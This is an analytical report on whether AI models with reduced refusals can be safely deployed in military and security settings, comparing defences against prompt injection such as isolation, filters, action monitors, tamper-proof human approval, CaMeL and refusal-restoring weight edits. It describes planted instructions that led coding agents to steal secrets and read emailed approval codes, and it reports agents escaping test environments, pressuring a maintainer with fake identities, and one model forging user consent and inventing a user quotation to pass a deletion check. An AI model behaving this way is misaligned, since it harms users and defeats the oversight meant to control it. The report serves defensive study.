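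A rule has to block every way of reaching the thing it protects. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent that was supposed to fix reported faults in a program. A permission rule barred the agent from reading a file of secret login details, but it could still run general commands. When a planted message in a fault report asked for the login details, agents built on seven of ten models used those commands at least once to obtain them and sent them to the attacker. If the operating system had made the file unreadable to the agent, the commands would have failed too.

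Permissions limit misuse less reliably. They stop a malicious analyst from using the agent to reach files it isn't allowed to open, but the analyst can still misuse the files it can open. Tight permissions also make the agent less useful, because if it can't send email or search other files, the analyst has to do that work by hand. CNAS expects the pressure to relax such limits to grow as models improve, because a system that analyses intelligence well becomes more valuable with more data, and one that plans operations well becomes more valuable when connected to command systems. The agency would then be giving up its best protection because the model was good at its job, even though that isn't evidence that the model is hard to hijack.

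### Filters that the customer runs

Developers run most of the filters described so far, but customers can also run their own to screen incoming documents for planted instructions and watch the agent's actions for anything outside its task. This suits organisations with unusual needs. Eoyang, for example, wants the military to replace civilian guardrails with its own, which would permit lethal planning but raise an alarm if someone asked for help stealing data or running a ransomware campaign from military systems.

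Filters for planted instructions have a poor record against determined attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The 12 included protective prompts and training methods as well as filters, so the result isn't only about perimeter defences. Still, a buyer should give little weight to a filter's published success rate unless the testers let attackers adapt.

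An attacker who targets an isolated network has a harder task than those researchers, because the attacker can't see which attempts failed. This advantage of isolation has limits. Breckenridge and colleagues prepared one sequence of messages for each kind of attack, including answers to objections that an agent might raise, and used it unchanged against all ten models. The attacks worked on most of the models without the attacker needing to see the agent's replies.

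When attacks are rare, most of a filter's alarms can also be false. If an agency's agents read 10,000 documents a day and five contain planted instructions, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents would raise about 100 false alarms and at most five real ones. Staff who find nothing wrong in 19 alarms out of 20 may stop checking carefully. The agency can make the filter less sensitive, but the filter will then miss more attacks.

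Monitoring an agent's actions can work better than reading documents, because the monitor needs only a description of what the agent is supposed to do. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a filter that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The company now asks outside testers to run a monitor that is given the scope of each exercise, and in August it was preparing similar rules for customers of Mythos 5.

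How quickly monitoring detects misbehaviour also matters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The behaviour began on July 25, but nobody noticed until July 28, when the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. A monitor built for the evaluation might have detected the behaviour three days earlier. By comparison, some of the runs Anthropic found in its July review dated back to April.

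### Human approval

A person who must approve each important action can stop an agent that every other defence has missed. In ten of the 122 runs in the AISI incident, agents took actions outside the task. In the worst run, an agent based on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press for its approval. The project's human maintainer refused. AISI writes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance.

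Approval fails completely if the agent can approve its own requests. Breckenridge and colleagues tested this in three settings, giving each agent a harmless task and then planting instructions in the material it read. The system prompt told agents to follow only the user. In one setting, an agent had a digital wallet with a $10 spending limit. To change the limit, someone had to enter a code that the wallet's provider sent to the owner's email. The agent could read the code because its task was to summarize the emails in that account.

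| Protection the agent bypassed | Models on which an attack worked at least once (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Emailed code for raising a spending limit | 7 |
| Emailed code for resetting a shopping password | 5 |
| Rule against reading a file of secrets | 7 |

The researchers ran each attack 50 times on each model. The open-weight Qwen and DeepSeek models were the easiest to hijack, and the more advanced GPT and Gemini models were generally harder to hijack than the smaller ones. No attack worked on a Claude model. That is a good result for model-level resistance, but with no successes in 50 runs, a true success rate of up to about 6% is still plausible. The researchers also didn't tailor the attack to Claude, so a targeted attacker might do better.

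To prevent this kind of bypass, Breckenridge and colleagues define an approval system that an agent can't take over. It must accept an honest person's approval and never accept one the person didn't give, even if the agent controls the whole computer. They prove that a person, that computer and the remote service can't meet both conditions on their own, because every message from the person passes through a machine the agent controls, and the service can't tell real messages from forgeries. The system therefore needs a trusted device outside the agent's control that can prove where its cryptographic keys came from, which many authenticator apps can't do. The researchers built a working version for phones and hardware wallets, on which the user approves by pressing a button or giving a fingerprint. Secure facilities often ban personal phones, so an agency would probably need a dedicated device.

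Even a perfect approval device records only that someone pressed the button. In response to the companies' negotiations with the Pentagon, Khlaaf argued that the human in the loop is likely to suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes. In her view, this makes the distinction between a system that advises on targets and one that selects them superficial in practice. Approval also takes time, and the more often an agent asks for it, the less attention each request gets. Approval works best for a few serious actions that a person can judge on sight, such as sending a file to an unfamiliar address.

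### Separating commands from data

A newer kind of design tries to make hijacking harmless, so nobody has to detect it. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL divides the agent's work between two models.

Suppose the analyst asks the agent to summarize the foreign report and email the summary to a supervisor. The first model receives only this request. It writes a short program that opens the report, has the second model summarize it, and sends the result to the supervisor. The second model reads the report but has no tools. If the report contains an order to forward the analyst's files, the second model may be completely fooled, but it can only return text, and that text can't add a forwarding step to the program.

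An attacker might instead try to change a detail within a step, such as the address. CaMeL therefore has ordinary software run the program and record where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before each action, the software checks this record against the organisation's rules. A rule might forbid sending internal material to an address taken from an outside document. The software enforces the rules regardless of what either model produces.

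CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent with no defence. It also processed nearly three times as much text on a typical task. The lost tasks include some where the agent can't plan until it has read the material. If the analyst says "do whatever this email asks", the first model can't write the program because it isn't allowed to see the email. Someone also has to write and maintain the rules, and an agent that often stops to ask for exceptions brings back the problems of human approval.

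This protection comes from how the system is built, which makes it a different and stronger kind of protection than a low attack success rate. It doesn't weaken when attackers adapt to the model, although they could still look for errors in the rules or the software that enforces them. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated worked this way.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six simpler designs that apply the same principle. In the strictest, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In another, a separate copy of the model reads each document, so a malicious document can't affect how the agent reads the others. All six make the agent less flexible, because once it has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any important action.

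CaMeL is the best available case that perimeter defences can make up for lost safeguards in privileged deployments. Its planning model never reads hostile text, so it matters much less whether removing refusals has also made the model easier to hijack. A helpful-only model could probably do the planning with little extra risk from outsiders. But CaMeL trusts the user's request by design. If a malicious analyst asks for ransomware, the planning model will plan the work and the second model will help with it, so preventing misuse still requires refusals, filters or supervision.

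### The corrupted summary

Suppose the foreign report states that two of the three bridges on a road can no longer carry heavy vehicles. It also contains an instruction, in text too faint for the analyst to notice, for any AI system summarizing the report to describe all three bridges as sound. The agent follows the instruction, and its summary goes to a commander who plans to move tanks along that road and will never see the original forty pages.

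Isolation doesn't help because nothing has left the network. Identity checks and permission limits don't help either, because the analyst is genuine and the agent has done only what it is allowed to do. An output filter would find no forbidden subject in a sentence about bridges. A person approving the summary would see a plausible paragraph and could discover the error only by reading the report. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL doesn't protect against this attack either, because it changes the summary's content but not the agent's actions.

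The damage may also spread. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* says that classified settings might reduce the risks of agents but not remove them, and that subtle manipulation inside a military workflow can spread quickly. Other staff might copy the claim about the bridges into their own plans. A second agent would then find the claim in a trusted internal document, and nobody would be warned that it came from a foreign report.

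An agency can reduce this risk, but each safeguard has gaps or takes up analysts' time. It could require a page reference for every claim and have ordinary software check that the quoted words appear there. That would catch an invented sentence but not an omitted one. It could also have separate copies of the model read several reports on the same road and flag contradictions, which helps only if other reports exist and the attacker hasn't reached those too. The analyst could also read some of the originals. Checking one summary in ten would give a one-in-ten chance of catching any particular error, and checking all of them would use up most of the time the agent had saved.

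Removing only the agent's refusals does the agency no harm here, since describing a bridge is not forbidden. But if the agent also loses its ability to ignore instructions in a document, perimeter defences are not a good replacement for that ability.

### Are these models fit for such settings at all?

One conclusion from this evidence is that well-designed limits still work when the model fails to refuse. No one can send a file over a connection that doesn't exist, and an agent can't send email without an account. An organisation can therefore plan for an attacker fooling the model. On this view, the recent failures came from bad engineering. OpenAI left a vulnerable service connected, Anthropic failed to check a network, and AISI chose to allow internet access. AISI itself writes that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

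The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argues instead that commercial models are unfit for military targeting and similar work with or without guardrails. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) objected in *Mind the Gap* that debate over these models had concentrated on whether they might help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon, and had neglected the surveillance and targeting systems in which armed forces were already using AI. Khlaaf has since said that models fall far short of the reliability that defence systems have long required, "regardless of oversight levels". In remarks republished by the institute, she called existing guardrails "deeply lacking" and doubted that companies unable to protect their systems in benign cases could do so in complex military operations.

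In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) also ask who decides how much risk is acceptable. They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped create the methods for judging the safety of nuclear power. Starr separated measuring a risk, which is work for experts, from deciding whether to accept it, which in a democracy belongs to society. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers could then test a design against a limit they had not chosen themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now set their own limits, and use words such as "safety" and "red-teaming" for practices much weaker than those the words describe in defence engineering.

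The weaker part of this case is Khlaaf's claim that generative models often achieve only about 50% accuracy. Accuracy depends heavily on the task, and a single figure can't settle whether a model is fit for a particular job. Many people would also ask how often a human analyst makes the same mistake. Khlaaf and Myers West reject that comparison because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. Their objection is persuasive for targeting, where one planted instruction could cause the same error in every copy of a model, but less so for sorting routine documents, where the organisation can measure the errors and correct them easily.

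Their demand for proof is harder to meet. In 1991 a software timing error caused a Patriot missile battery to miss an incoming missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. CNAS notes that engineers can check how conventional software will behave by tracing its explicit rules, but can't do this for a neural network. They can still inspect the perimeter defences that limit a model's actions, because permissions and network connections are conventional software or hardware, but the problem remains for the summary about the bridges, which the model writes.

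CNAS is more optimistic than AI Now about what military AI could achieve, and under its January 2026 strategy the Pentagon accepts imperfect models so that it can move quickly. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a narrower position. In its article, David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the risk remaining after all these precautions. An agency could follow that advice by having an agent sort and translate reports inside a closed network, while people who have read the originals judge whether the bridges will hold.

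## Can refusals be reduced while resistance to manipulation is kept?

Defences outside the model can't catch a falsified summary, so an organisation that wants fewer refusals still needs a model that resists planted instructions. The best-tested way to reduce refusals and keep that resistance is to remove the filters on one subject and leave the model's weights unchanged. Training a model to be more permissive in one field might also work, but developers have published very little about how easy such models are to hijack. Permissions that a model reads as text are easy to forge, and any protection stored in the weights lasts only until someone changes them again.

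### Lifting the filters on one subject

At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8, which was an obstacle for biologists. Anthropic planned to address this by lifting only the biology and chemistry filters for them. It has kept subjects separate since then, with different verification programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity.

The customer keeps the filters on other subjects and the model's trained refusals. Anthropic measured those refusals alone by running Mythos 5.1 as a coding agent without its extra safeguards. It gave the model 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, each ten times. The model refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. The customer loses the filter that might have caught the remaining tenth of malicious requests, and a dishonest employee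 could keep trying after a refusal.

Lifting the cybersecurity filter also stops a coding agent from being switched to the weaker fallback model. Anthropic left the subject filters off in its July tests with Gray Swan's automated attacker. In September, it published results for the same 40-scenario coding test with the filters on, so Opus 4.8 took over whenever the cybersecurity filter fired. The table shows how much this can matter, using the share of hijacking attempts that succeeded with extended reasoning on.

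| Model | Filters off (July) | Filters on (September) | Requests that Opus 4.8 answered in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (off), Fable 5 (on) | 0.45% | 9.70% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 2.68% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.3% | None |

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, yet attacks succeeded about 20 times as often on the version with filters. A change in the attacker probably doesn't explain the difference, because Sonnet 5, which never passed a request to another model, had the same result both times. The results for Fable 5.1 also suggest that the difference comes from requests passed to another model. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

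Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, which succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1. Every success came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a hijack. paddo's claim about the fallback model therefore holds for these coding tests, but not for the browser test, where 8 of the 29 successful attacks worked on Fable 5.1 itself.

Security firms that have the filter lifted can't assume they would be safe from the stronger attacker. The filter diverts requests that look like cyberattacks, so the 2,826 requests that Fable answered were probably the least suspicious ones. Without the filter, Mythos would have to handle every request itself, and the September tests covered only the public version. The stronger attacker also succeeded against Fable 5 and Opus 5 directly, without relying on a fallback.

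A developer could remove the weak point by having the filter end the task instead of handing it to an older model, but this would interrupt more work. Either way, the approach depends on the developer running the model, because a customer who holds the weights can switch off every filter, including those on subjects they were never cleared for.

### Models that are permissive in one field

In May 2026, OpenAI offered security professionals a choice of three levels of access to GPT-5.5, which predates the current GPT-6 series. According to The Decoder, the public version had the standard restrictions, a middle level had relaxed filters for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, meant for authorised penetration testing, had the fewest restrictions. The programme still blocked requests to steal passwords or attack other people's systems.

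OpenAI describes the cyber version as having the "most permissive behavior", which could result from retraining, lighter filters or both. It seems to have the same skills as the ordinary model. SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber* reports scores of 81.9% for the cyber version and 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The two models therefore appear to differ in which requests they refuse.

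The cyber version of GPT-5.5 has unknown resistance to manipulation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection, but it is dated April 23, two weeks before OpenAI announced the cyber version. OpenAI does not seem to have published separate results for that version on either misuse or injection. The results for the ordinary model's weights should still apply if OpenAI only relaxed the filters, but they may not if it retrained the weights.

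The closest experimental evidence comes from David and Gervais, who found that training small Qwen models on permitted security tasks barely increased their compliance with other harmful requests. That is encouraging about misuse, but the experiment did not test whether the models would follow planted instructions.

Removing refusals in only one field has another drawback for security teams. In an invented example, an agent is fooled by 10% of planted instructions, 40% of those instructions ask for something forbidden, and the agent refuses three-quarters of the forbidden ones. Attacks then succeed 7% of the time. If half of the forbidden instructions concern cybersecurity, removing refusals in that field alone raises the rate to 8.5%, compared with 10% if the developer removes all refusals. But someone who hides instructions in malware will mostly want the agent to do things related to cybersecurity.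 If all the forbidden instructions fall in that field, the rate reaches 10% even when the developer removes only cybersecurity refusals. A model modified this way may therefore be least protected against the attackers whose files it has to read.

### Permission by prompt or by identity

A developer could also leave the model and filters unchanged and tell the model who is asking. For example, the system prompt might state that the user is an authorised penetration tester. This takes almost no effort and is easy to reverse. System prompts affect what models agree to, and Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat app's system prompt improved how the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. Prompts can also make a model's behaviour worse. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to follow prompts to assert falsehoods, such as that the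 moon landing was faked, when it classed the request as low in harm in its reasoning.

Reducing refusals without weakening resistance to manipulation is hard because a model can't check claims of permission, such as a user's claim that a client ordered a penetration test. Anthropic measures how models handle such claims in an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions, in which one model plays users and operators and another grades the tested model's behaviour. One measure, "accepting unverifiable authorization", covers cases where a model treats an unproven claim of authority as verified and then does something it would otherwise have declined. Mythos 5.1 did this more than Opus 5 and about as much as Mythos 5. Anthropic called the increase over Opus 5 worrying.

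The audit result mainly concerns misuse, where a user lies about having permission. But an outsider could plant the same lie in a document the model reads. For example, a foreign report might state that the agency's security office has approved the transfer of all related files. A model that readily accepts such claims from its user may accept this one almost as readily, though the audit gives no separate figure for claims planted in documents.

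Models can also forge permissions. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model once asked a second agent to post a code review. The second agent refused because a message from another agent "isn't consent". Fable 5.1 then started a new agent and gave it an order in the user's name, falsely claiming that the user had written the review. The user had only typed "post". A separate safeguard blocked the command. In another case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model passed it by inventing a quotation from the user. Such workarounds occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored, but an organisation that runs millions of agent steps would expect some.

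Identity checks avoid this problem if ordinary software performs them. After the user logs in, the software looks up the account's permissions and selects the right filters or model version before the model reads anything. A prompt therefore cannot change those permissions. Tying permissions to the account also makes the login more valuable to a thief. From June 1, 2026, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive cyber models to turn on extra account protection. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login system resists phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to steal credentials.

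Once the analyst has logged in, however, the relaxed filters apply to the whole session, including any instructions planted in documents. A better design would apply the extra permissions only to requests the analyst typed. The surrounding software can identify those requests, but after the model has combined them with the report, the software can't easily determine which one led to an action. Separating commands from data, as CaMeL does, is the most direct way to trace actions to their source.

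### Adversarial training after the refusals are gone

A developer that has to change the weights could reduce refusals first and then retrain the model to resist planted instructions. The two kinds of training don't obviously conflict, but nobody seems to have published a test of this sequence. The character training that gave helpful-only models a more stable personality was not a test of it either.

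If the developer uses the second round to reward the model for refusing when a document looks suspicious, the training could bring back the refusals that the customer wanted removed. Rewarding it for completing the task avoids this. The training examples should also resemble the customer's work. A malware analyst's agent needs practice with hostile code that contains planted instructions, which a general set of poisoned emails would not provide.

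Even a good result after retraining could be misleading if the developer tests the model with an old attacker. When Gray Swan trained its attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, the attacker's success rate against Opus 5 with extended reasoning rose from 2.68% to 90.93% in the same 40 coding scenarios. Opus 4.8 answered some of those requests, so the figures describe the product as a whole rather than Opus 5 alone.

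Later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, might also undo the adversarial training. An agency that fine-tunes a hardened model on its own reports would therefore have to repeat that training, and few customers have the attack examples or the expertise to do so.

### Restoring refusals by editing the weights

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, propose a cheap repair for models that have lost refusals through fine-tuning. Their method, SPECTRA, needs the original model from before the fine-tuning. It finds the refusal direction in that model's internal activity, the same kind of direction that ablation removes, and strengthens it in the fine-tuned model:

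W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

Here W is one of the model's weight matrices, r is the original model's refusal direction, and α sets the strength of the edit. Π keeps only the part of the matrix's output that is most active when the model processes harmful requests. If h is the output before the edit, the output afterwards is

h′ = h + α (r · Πh) r

A harmful request produces a large value of r · Πh, which pushes the model towards refusal. A harmless request should produce a value near zero, so the model answers as before. The edit requires no further training and no examples of harmful requests from the customer's field.

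The researchers tested five public models that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The table shows attack success rates before and after the edit. GCG is an automated jailbreak that uses the model's weights.

| Fine-tuned model | GCG jailbreak | Harmful requests in the model's own field |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
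| Llama 2, finance | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

The repair worked much better on Gemma than on the legal and financial versions of Llama. On 1,000 ordinary requests, the rate of mistaken refusals shifted only slightly, by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points. Most knowledge scores barely changed, although the financial Gemma model lost five points on one reading test.

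All the models were small and old by current standards, with 7 or 9 billion weights, and the researchers had to tune the strength of the edit for each one. They also expect that attackers could get around the method by adapting to it. In long conversations, some edited models became worse at remembering earlier instructions and others became better. The original scores were too low to support a firm conclusion, but an operator would want to check for memory loss, because an agent that forgets its standing rules is easier to misuse.

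SPECTRA restores refusals, and the researchers tested it only on harmful requests and jailbreaks. It might stop a hijacked agent from writing malware, but it would probably do little about a planted order to forward files, because that order doesn't resemble the harmful requests used to build Π. For the same reason, a developer might be able to leave a privileged customer's permitted subjects out of those requests and restore refusals only on the others, though nobody has tested this.

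SPECTRA also can't stop a customer who has the weights from removing the refusals. Everything the edit adds lies along r, so ablating that one direction removes the repair completely. The method is therefore useful for repairing accidental damage but not for enforcing a licence.

### Testing the altered model

Published results often describe a different system from the one a privileged customer receives. Anthropic ran its September injection tests on Fable 5.1, the public version, because that is what most users have. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time, but another model took over in 23% of the runs. Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep its blocking filters on, so a customer without those filters will need results from the developer or from its own tests.

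The most useful test is to run the same injection attacks on the model before and after it is altered, with the same tools, filters and agent software. Published research lacks this comparison. The operator should record which model answered each request, and should score planted orders to do something forbidden separately from ordinary ones, such as forwarding a file. If only the forbidden orders succeed more often on the altered version, it has lost refusals. If the ordinary orders also succeed more often, it has lost some of its ability to ignore instructions from the wrong source.

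An operator testing resistance to manipulation should let the attacker adapt and run enough attempts on each important task. If no attack succeeds in n independent attempts, a true success rate of up to about 3/n is still plausible. Ruling out a rate above 1% on a single task therefore takes about 300 attempts, all of which must fail.

The operator should test forged permissions separately. It can put the same false authorisation in a user's message, a document and a message from another agent, then check whether any of them gets the model to do work that the account's verified permissions do not allow. It should also send harmful requests that fall outside the permitted field, with and without an instruction to refuse them, to check whether the model now refuses less there too and whether written rules still work.

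A test of an analyst's agent that looks only for forbidden actions would miss the false report about the bridges. The operator should plant instructions to change or omit facts and compare each summary with the original text. The test should also include harmless sentences that look like commands, to check that the agent keeps them in its summaries.

The weaknesses Anthropic lists in its own audit suggest further cases to test. The audit has limited coverage of very long tasks, models working together, and how a model behaves after a jailbreak. It could also include more tasks that are impossible to complete within the rules. Most of its sessions are in English, so an agency that reads foreign documents should run its tests in the languages of those documents.

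The operator should test the exact file and settings it will deploy, because compression or an outdated template can change a model's behaviour as much as the intended edit. It should rerun the full set of tests whenever it fine-tunes the model, changes a filter or gives the agent a new tool.
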